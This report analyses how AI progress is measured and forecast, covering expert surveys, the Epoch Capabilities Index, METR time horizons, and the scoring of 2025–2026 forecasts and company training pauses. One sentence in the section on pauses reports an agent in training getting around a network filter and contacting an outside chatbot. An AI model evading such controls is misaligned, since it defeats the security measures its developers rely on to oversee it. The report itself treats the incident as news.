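The losses can't be added together, because they would total 210%. The inputs overlap, since a laboratory with half the money would also hire fewer researchers and buy fewer computers.

In 2023 respondents again thought that cheaper computing had mattered most. Algorithms, joint first in 2016, now ranked at the bottom with researcher effort, according to the preprint by Grace and colleagues. Respondents' views may have changed because laboratories had improved language models largely by training bigger ones on more data. But the 2016 medians came from so few people that chance could account for some of the change.

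Computing may have ranked first partly because of how the question was worded. In most of the questions, respondents imagined an input being halved. For computing, respondents in 2016 read that hardware costs had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years and were asked to imagine a factor of 5 instead, which is roughly half as far on a logarithmic scale. A fixed budget would then have bought only a quarter as much computing by the end of the decade as it really did. Halving the budget, as in the funding question, would have reduced the computing it could buy only by half.

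The questions also included sample answers, and people tend to give answers close to the samples they see. The samples were 75% and 20% for computing, 50% and 20% for researcher effort, and only one sample, 20%, for each of data and funding. The samples can't fully explain the responses, because the medians for data and funding were twice that 20%.

Grace and colleagues suspect a more basic problem, that some respondents misunderstood the question. For every input, far more people than they expected answered 0%, meaning no difference, or 100%, meaning that all progress would have been lost. Few researchers probably thought that AI would have made no progress with half the funding.

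Some respondents may have mistakenly entered the progress that would have remained instead of the progress that would have been lost. Someone who thought funding made no difference would then write 100. A person who meant 50% would write the same number either way, so such mistakes would pull the medians towards 50% and make the inputs look more alike than respondents believed. The preprint had used the fairly even answers as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress. The journal version leaves that argument out, which was sensible given so many doubtful answers.

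### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Checking researchers' impressions requires a measure of AI capability that covers several years. No single benchmark does this well, because scores near the maximum can understate progress. A model that scores 98% may be far better than one that scored 95% two years earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

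The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch assumes that each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D, and that the model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D scores 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and *a* that best fit all the known scores together. Not every model has to take every test, as long as enough models and tests overlap to link them.

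If two hypothetical benchmarks have difficulties of 120 and 150, and *a* is 0.1 for both, a model with a capability of 130 should score 73% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. A model at 145 should score 92% and 38%. The same 15-point rise in the index therefore adds 19 percentage points to the score on the easier benchmark and 26 on the harder one.

The units on Epoch's scale are arbitrary, set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A rise from 130 to 140 counts as equal to a rise from 150 to 160 only because, in Epoch's formula, both multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount. A claim that progress has sped up depends on accepting that scale.

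In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best available score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The later rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. A bent line always fits data at least as well as a straight one, so the exact month is less reliable than the change in slope. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering, five months after the bend.

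Progress has remained faster, but it doesn't seem to have sped up further. Epoch later estimated, using data to 1 September 2026, that the rate since September 2024 was 14 points a year. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a score of 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5, released 13 months earlier.

The index's faster rise after April 2024 can't confirm what researchers reported in 2016, 2022 or 2023, because all three surveys took place before it. The December 2024 survey was the first that could have reflected the change, but the effect on a typical respondent would have been small. For someone with five years' experience, the second half of that time began in mid-2022, and only its last eight months fell in the faster period. If the index had risen by 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, it would have gained 20 points in the first half and about 25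 in the second, a difference of less than a quarter even though the annual pace had nearly doubled.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses a unit that is easier to picture, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the unit.

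They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. METR paid people with relevant skills to do most of them and recorded their times. Where it had no usable recording, it estimated the time. It then ran each AI model on the tasks several times and fitted a curve for the chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

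Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a *b* of 0.6 should succeed at 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its chance of success reaches 80% only for tasks of about 12 minutes or less, so for a user who needs reliable results, the horizon is much shorter than 60 minutes.

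The time horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, though people often misread it as how long the model can keep working. A model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, or run for a whole day and fail.

Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, so that steady doubling makes a straight line. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and measured the models again. The slope of the line depends on the release date at which it starts.

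| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 48 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 295 times |

The yearly factor follows from the doubling time *d*, in days:

yearly factor = 2^(365/d)

A doubling time of 89 days gives 365/89 = 4.1 doublings a year, and 2 to the power of 4.1 is about 17. A doubling time of 196 days gives 1.86 doublings, or growth of 3.6 times a year. Between the first and last rows, the doubling time falls by slightly more than half, but yearly growth rises almost fivefold because the doubling time is in the exponent. A forecaster would expect a one-hour horizon to grow to about 3.6 hours in a year at the slower rate, or 17 hours at the faster one.

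The full series also includes the recent models, so growth before 2024 must have been slower than the 196-day figure suggests. METR's data therefore show progress speeding up, as Epoch's do. Together, these results are weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because both organisations measure many of the same models on tests weighted towards similar skills.

The 89-day figure is the least reliable of the three because it covers the shortest period and the fewest models. In METR's January figures, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. Those two models alone imply a doubling time of 113 days. In March 2026 METR corrected its analysis, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but this adds only a few days to the doubling time. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated that METR's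 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, or growing about sevenfold a year. About four months now seems a safer estimate of the recent doubling time than three.

At that pace, survey results go out of date quickly. Portfolio points out that the answers from the December 2024 wave were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in 18 months.

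### Where the measures fail

METR can accurately estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if its tests include many tasks that the model fails. The original set had 14 tasks that take a person more than eight hours, and the enlarged one has 31. When a model succeeds at nearly all of these long tasks, its success curve stays above 50% across the measured range, and METR has to extend the curve beyond its longest tasks. A few successes or failures can then change the estimate by many hours.

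By spring 2026, METR's tasks were too short to measure an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview precisely. METR put the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Because the figure is a lower limit, it can't show whether growth has sped up, slowed or stayed the same. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they are expensive to make, because METR has to write them, check them and pay skilled people for days of work on each one.

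Epoch can add harder benchmarks more easily, since other organisations keep producing them, but its scale has a similar problem at the top. When the best model gets nearly full marks on most tests, its score depends on the few that remain difficult, so a flaw in one of them affects the score much more.

Time horizons also depend on which people METR uses for comparison. Kwa, West and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. The people METR timed were skilled but usually new to the task. If METR had timed people who already knew the project, models' horizons would be much shorter, but the doubling time would change little, provided the ratio between the two groups' times is the same for short and long tasks.

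The bias towards software can affect both. A program is easy to score with automatic tests, and AI companies can train models on the same kind of task. Progress on METR's tasks may therefore be faster than on work whose quality is hard to check or that depends on other people. METR compared several fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, but grew at a similar rate. Progress in self-driving cars was slower.

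Epoch's index covers more subjects, but it also consists of tests that a model can take on a computer, many of them in mathematics, coding and science. Neither measure includes physical tasks such as folding laundry or wiring a house. ESPAI's respondents described the area they knew best, so a robotics researcher who saw no speed-up could have been right about robotics while both measures were rising faster.

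## Forecasts made for 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, scores on language and mathematics tests had risen far beyond what most participants in Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament XPT had expected. If forecasters had learned from those underestimates, their newer forecasts should be either close to the results or too high in some cases and too low in others.

In the winter of 2024–25, the website AI Digest asked people what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025, and that date has passed. LEAP has asked its experts about the end of 2026. It is too early to give most of their answers a final score, but some of the medians already look too low.

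### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest collected forecasts from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and kept those of 421 people, who could skip any question. It recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73% claimed professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half of the forecasters expected machines to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030. ESPAI's respondents, surveyed in December 2024, gave 2042 for HLMI, a harder milestone.

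Five questions were about the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the benchmarks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 means matching an expert's reference solution. FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems. In SWE-bench Verified, models have to fix 500 real bugs in Python software. In OSWorld, they operate a desktop computer, for instance to add page numbers to a document. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.

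Respondents also forecast the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They predicted what share of Americans would tell the pollster Gallup that advancing technology was the country's most important problem.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | Actual change ÷ forecast change | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
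| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 | 87% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 | 87% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 | 86% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 | 70% |
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 | 58% |
| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 | 73% |

In the fifth column, 1.0 is a perfect forecast and a higher number means the median forecaster expected too little change. The benchmark forecasts were almost exact on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. Between 111 and 149 people per question gave an 80% interval, and across the five benchmarks 81% of those intervals contained the result. That is far better than in 2022, when both language-model scores fell outside the Hypermind forecasters' 90% intervals. However, all of these intervals were tested against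 only five results, one per benchmark.

The near-perfect FrontierMath median was partly luck. OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open, and the best reported score rose from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median afterwards about 10 points too high. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people on the leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after it. The median of the two groups combined happened to be 40%. The earlier group repeated the mistake of 2021, because o3 passed their median forecast for the end of 2025 before 2024 was over.

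Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and described the forecast as fairly close, but later corrected the result to 72.6%, which raised the error from 6 to 13 points. The share of intervals in the table may predate that correction. Computer-science students had scored 72.4% on the original tasks. OSWorld's makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the best model of late 2025 did not take quite the same test that the forecasters had considered.

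On Cybench, the survey gave respondents an outdated starting point. The best score AI Digest knew of was 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Adding the 27-point gain that forecasters predicted to 45% would have given 72%, still 10 points too low. Many forecasters had also partly misjudged what companies would disclose. They expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because skill at hacking attracts scrutiny, but Anthropic published its result for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company ran (82%).

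The one overestimate, on SWE-bench Verified, may have little to do with models' ability to program. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because earlier checks had put the error rate at 5–10%. But in February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. A model could pass some of those tests if it had seen the original fix in training, and OpenAI found that this had also happened. Without such exposure, models probably could not have scored 88%.

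AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. For help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the median was 30%, and Epoch AI counts that as having happened too. The three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. The weapons result is debatable, because OpenAI rewrote its rating system in April 2025 and Binksmith and colleagues at first expected to leave the question undecided. Without the weapons question, the average falls to 0.14.

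So this group didn't systematically underestimate benchmark progress. But AI Digest's readers were unusually convinced that AI would advance quickly, and people like them might have done better than most in 2021 as well, so we can't conclude from their results that forecasters in general had improved.

The forecasters were about right on benchmarks, but this does little to support their median date of 2030 for human-level AI. The AI Futures Project, whose researcher Eli Lifland decided how the questions resolved, suggests that the world would "naively" seem to be on track for that date. However, respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it sooner, although the difference was well within chance (p = 0.39). Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that AI with high scores would be far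 from human level.

### Revenue and public concern

The median respondent expected the three companies' revenue to reach $16 billion, just over half the actual $30.4 billion. The low forecast is odd for a group so confident in AI, especially since the survey included OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for all of 2025, which implied an annualised figure above that by December.

An outdated baseline explains some of the error. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, and by December the three companies were probably earning about $6.4 billion a year. Respondents who multiplied that baseline started too low by a factor of 1.36. Their forecast also implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, but it grew about 4.75 times, which adds a factor of 1.4. Together these factors give the whole error of 1.9, so the baseline accounts for at most about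 half of it. It accounts for less if respondents noticed that the figure was four months old and adjusted for it.

Another possible reason for the error is that respondents misread "annualised revenue" as the total for the year. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she first suspected she had done this, because her forecast of about $17 billion was very close to the companies' total revenue for 2025. She then realised that she must have multiplied the survey's baseline, which was already annualised, so her forecast was also annualised. Epoch AI read the 33 explanations that respondents wrote for this question and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year. The rest were too vague to tell.

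Forecasters made the opposite error about public concern. They expected the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem to more than quadruple, to 2%, but it rose to about 0.6%. Some respondents had expected job losses and safety worries to make people think more about the subject. The measure is crude, because a person who fears losing work to AI might answer "the economy" or "unemployment", and because a handful of people in a monthly poll can noticeably change a percentage this small. The low figure suggests that few people considered technology the top problem, but doesn't show that the rest were untroubled by it.

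### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

LEAP's panel is broader than AI Digest's readership. *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts (including 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Most of the panel's questions concern 2030 or later. The table shows the questions with a forecast for 2026 or with relevant events in 2026.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Latest evidence |
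|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems, 2026 | 14% | – | – | At least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 | Probable tie, July 2026 |
| A major government blocks an AI release on safety grounds | 2030 | 2030 | – | US order in June 2026 didn't qualify |
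| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 | $25–31 billion | – | – | Year not over |

(The dash marks medians that the Institute's summaries leave out.)

The experts' clearest miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test that takes new problems from contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, so that models are less likely to have seen the solutions. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel forecast that the best score on the hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, about five years earlier than the experts forecast.

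GPT-5.2 achieved this on the set of problems from the third quarter of 2025. Later sets may be harder, so the best model at the end of 2026 could conceivably score lower on the newest set. The forecast will still be too low, because the Forecasting Research Institute has said the question will resolve at 33% or higher.

However, a reader pointed out in a comment on the Institute's article that the set contained only 15 hard problems, so luck can matter a lot. GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel was asked, the four best models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in 20. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for a single model's score, but the question counts the best result by any model. If 20 models of that ability took the test independently, the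 chance that at least one would reach 33% is about 60%. The result therefore shows that 14% was a poor forecast of the best score, but it is weaker evidence that models' programming ability had improved as much as the score did.

These experts had less excuse than the forecasters of 2021, because the Institute had published its report on the XPT misses in September 2025, two months before the survey opened. Some panelists did expect much more than the median, including the quarter of superforecasters who put the best score for 2030 at 60% or higher.

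The forecasts for METR's time horizon look more reasonable so far, though probably still too low. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours and only 18 minutes below the experts' median.

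The medians also implied slower growth than the recent trend. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.2 months, a rate that would bring it to about 6 hours by the end of December. Experts expected growth to slow after that, since they forecast that the first model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would arrive in 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

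The year-end figure could still be below the experts' median. Another correction as large as METR's in March could lower the estimate for Mythos to about 2.5 hours.

### Forecasts about AI forecasters

LEAP also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares their forecasts of real events. The superforecasters on the panel gave the earliest median date, 2028, while the experts' median was 2030.

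In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the models. A simple extension of the trend put the tie in late 2026, earlier than any of the medians LEAP later collected. The tie may have come even sooner, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Parity is not the same as outperforming superforecasters, so the question remains open, but the models would have to stay at parity for a long time for the experts' forecast of 2030 to be right.

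Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the announcement. The company sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The human scores come from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. AI systems now answer different questions, so the Institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty. The company's earlier article, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, reports that several panelists expected an early win for AI because many questions concern weather, sports or financial data, and because so many systems are tested that one will eventually pass the mark by chance.

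Other comparisons are less favourable to AI. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters beat the best bots on questions about events from January to May 2026. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the ForecastBench questions that come with a prediction-market price. After adjusting for the number of forecasters on the leaderboard (527), it found that none had done better than the price they were given. A system could therefore come close to the superforecasters on those questions by copying the market price. Even if AI beats the ForecastBench mark in 2027, people may reasonably disagree about whether it forecasts better than a superforecaster.

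### Are forecasts of adoption worse?

Cotra slightly overestimated progress on most benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue. She noticed that this was the opposite of the usual view, which is that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how soon AI becomes useful. AI Digest's other respondents also did worse on revenue than on any benchmark, which might suggest that capabilities are easier to forecast than their effects on the world.

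Part of the contrast comes from the scale. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low, while revenue has no such limit. Measured by odds, the Cybench error was larger than the revenue error. The Cybench result of 82% means odds of success 2.8 times those implied by the forecast of 62%, while revenue was 1.9 times its forecast. The share of 80% intervals that contained the result is a fairer comparison, because each person chose a range to suit the question. Revenue still did worst, with 58% of intervals containing the result. Public concern, at 73%, did slightly better than Cybench. The evidence that adoption is harder to forecast therefore comes mainly from one question about three companies.

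The two real-world errors also went in opposite directions, so forecasters who responded by raising all their estimates of AI's impact would have made their forecasts of public concern worse. Epoch AI thinks forecasters did worse on these questions partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. That is plausible, but FrontierMath had existed for less than two months when respondents began answering, and those who saw o3's score still came within about 10 points of the actual result.

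Revenue seems to be exceeding forecasts again in 2026. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a median forecast of $110 billion for the same three companies' combined annualised revenue in December 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than $300 billion. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. If both reports are right, these two companies had together passed her December median for all three by late September. Cotra also forecast a best score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September, roughly in line with the trend she was extending.

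Revenue measures how much customers pay AI companies, not how much work AI does or whether it makes anyone more productive. LEAP has better questions on that, but their outcomes won't be known until later. Its median expert expects people with up to a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies through 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Even if the forecast is right, it will be hard to tell how much of the drop AI caused, since some panelists blamed the wider economy.

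Forecasts of political responses are even harder to score. The median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster who expected governments to intervene soon was therefore right in substance, but the question hasn't yet resolved in their favor.

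The Forecasting Research Institute's published accuracy report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers XPT and not LEAP, but LEAP's repeated waves show whether panelists are changing their minds. The Institute compared how 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. Experts' average rating rose by 0.20 points and superforecasters' by 0.39. The superforecasters had been further off about AI in XPT, so they had more to correct, and after nine months their average was still slightly below the experts'.

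## Expected slowdowns and sudden acceleration

AI progress could slow because current methods stop producing improvements, or because governments or companies decide to hold back. It could speed up if AI systems take over so much of the work of building AI that each generation arrives sooner than the last. Commentators often confuse these possibilities. They assume that researchers expect a slowdown if they doubt that today's methods will lead to general intelligence, or if they would like AI to advance more slowly.

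In LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon, the experts' median was 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 and didn't reach eight hours until 2030. That implies one doubling roughly every two and a half to three years, compared with about every four months recently. These forecasts also don't show why the experts expected such a sharp slowdown. Some may have expected money for computing to run out, and others may have expected regulation.

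### Whether current methods will run out

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report by its presidential panel on the future of AI research. The panel had surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, and 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Someone who held this view could still expect ten more years of rapid gains that stop short of AGI, or expect researchers to find new methods before the old ones stop producing gains, so it was not a forecast that progress would level off.

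The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach. Since late 2024, companies have improved their models partly by training them to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI found that these reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. If this training counts as a current approach, scaling current approaches was still producing better models, but if it was a new idea, the sceptics may have been right that scaling alone wouldn't be enough, even though the new idea arrived before progress levelled off. Epoch's index kept rising by about 14 points a year until September 2026, so progress on tests hadn't levelled off in the 18 months after the AAAI report. We still don't know whether scaling will reach AGI.

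LEAP's organisers described three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. The scenarios describe what AI can do cheaply and reliably, not how widely people use it. In the rapid scenario, AI can write Pulitzer-worthy novels, do years of research in days or weeks and develop cures for cancer by itself. In the slow one, AI remains an assistant and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people. On average, experts gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%, which leaves about half for moderate.

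Even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress. By 2030, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objects that panelists had no option for stagnation. The critic thinks that calling this much progress "slow" could raise everyone's expectations, and points out that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect comparable household robots until mid-2032.

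One of the LEAP report's authors replied that panelists had to pick the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. His reply addresses the missing option but not whether the scenarios may have shifted people's expectations, which the Institute could measure only by giving some panelists different scenarios. Because "slow" covered anything slower, the answers also can't show how many experts expected a plateau. An expert who thought AI would stall in 2026 and one who expected five years of modest, useful gains would both have chosen "slow".

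### What the LEAP percentages mean

A separate dispute was about what the 28% and 23% measured. Panelists were asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, so they were predicting how the panel would vote. The Institute had presented the figures as the chance of each scenario.

Two invented panelists, Elena and Farid, show why this matters. Elena is sure that AI in 2030 will lie between the slow and moderate scenarios, and that 28% of the panel will vote for slow. Farid thinks there is a 28% chance that AI will stagnate, in which case everyone will vote for slow, and a 72% chance that it will advance so much that nobody will. If the Institute scores answers by their squared error, both should answer 28%, because each expects that vote share on average. But Farid thinks the slow scenario has a 28% chance of winning the vote, while Elena thinks it is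 almost certain to lose.

The critic makes the same point with an election. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote might have an 80% or 90% chance of winning, rather than a 55% chance.

The Institute asked the question this way because nobody can measure objectively which of three long descriptions fits the world best, but the organisers can count the panel's votes in 2030 and reward the people who predicted them well. The LEAP author at first defended calling the results probabilities, provided that readers understood them as the chance of each scenario being voted the best match. On 2 December 2025, after further criticism by the blogger titotal, the Institute changed the report to give the share of panelists that the average expert thinks will choose each scenario.

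That correction was right, and it makes the result less useful for judging whether experts expect a slowdown. The expected votes suggest that most experts thought the middle scenario was the most likely match, but the Institute can't tell from the answers it collected how confident they were. To find out, it would have to ask for a vote share and a probability separately.

### Wanting a slowdown and expecting one

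In 2023 the ESPAI organisers asked respondents which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so that cautious laboratories would not lose ground to reckless ones.

| Preferred pace | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
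| The current pace | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

In the ESPAI survey, 34.7% wanted slower progress and 38.4% wanted faster progress, but three times as many people wanted "much faster" as "much slower". In AAAI's survey, about 70% opposed halting research aimed at AGI until people could fully control such systems. These results are compatible, since someone who prefers a somewhat slower pace can still oppose a halt.

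Neither result is a forecast, because a researcher may want AI companies to slow down and still be sure that they won't, especially if the researcher can't assume that everyone would slow down together. No large survey of researchers seems to have asked how likely AI companies were to pause their own training. ESPAI's organisers didn't, and neither did AI Digest in its survey for 2025. LEAP came closest with a question about whether a major government would restrict an AI release on safety grounds, and the median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2030. ESPAI's HLMI question may have steered respondents away from the subject, because they had to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption.

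Companies then did pause some of their work, in August and September 2026.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | Work it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement-learning training of its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks |
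| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the developers' software rewards successful attempts. The September pause came after an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

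These pauses were responses to security failures, and the companies had not given up on faster progress. A two-week pause is 4% of a year and delays later work by at most two weeks if the staff then carry on as before. OpenAI's September pause had no fixed end and covered more, so it could have had a larger effect.

In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that several rival companies supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. It also reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or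 October. Anthropic evidently kept building more capable models despite its partial pause and Amodei's appeal.

### The intelligence-explosion argument

Since 2016, ESPAI's organisers have asked respondents about an argument for sudden acceleration. The argument is that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents choose how likely the argument is to be broadly correct, from "quite unlikely" (0–20%) to "quite likely" (81–100%).

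The answers hardly changed between 2016 and 2023. In both years, about half of the respondents thought the argument had at least a roughly even chance of being correct, and fewer than a third called it likely or quite likely. Respondents in 2016 also gave a median chance of 10% that machines would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of HLMI, with the middle half of answers between 1% and 25%.

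Those answers stayed steady even though the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 alone. This may be because the question assumes that AI already does nearly all the research. ChatGPT could have persuaded respondents that such a world would arrive sooner without changing what they thought would happen in it. Although they had seen language models improve quickly, AI was not yet doing most of the work of improving AI.

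In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study with eight experts in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that "effective compute" would grow as much, proportionally, in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

Effective compute measures the combined effect of more computing and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing as an old one, and better algorithms have halved the computing needed for any given performance, effective compute has grown by a factor of four. Tripling the pace of progress cubes the yearly growth factor. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in six years. To grow as much in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold each year.

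The median expert gave this acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked how their forecasts would change if AI systems outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Superhuman scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks alone would not change either group's forecasts much, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. The experts thought the acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained far more sceptical.

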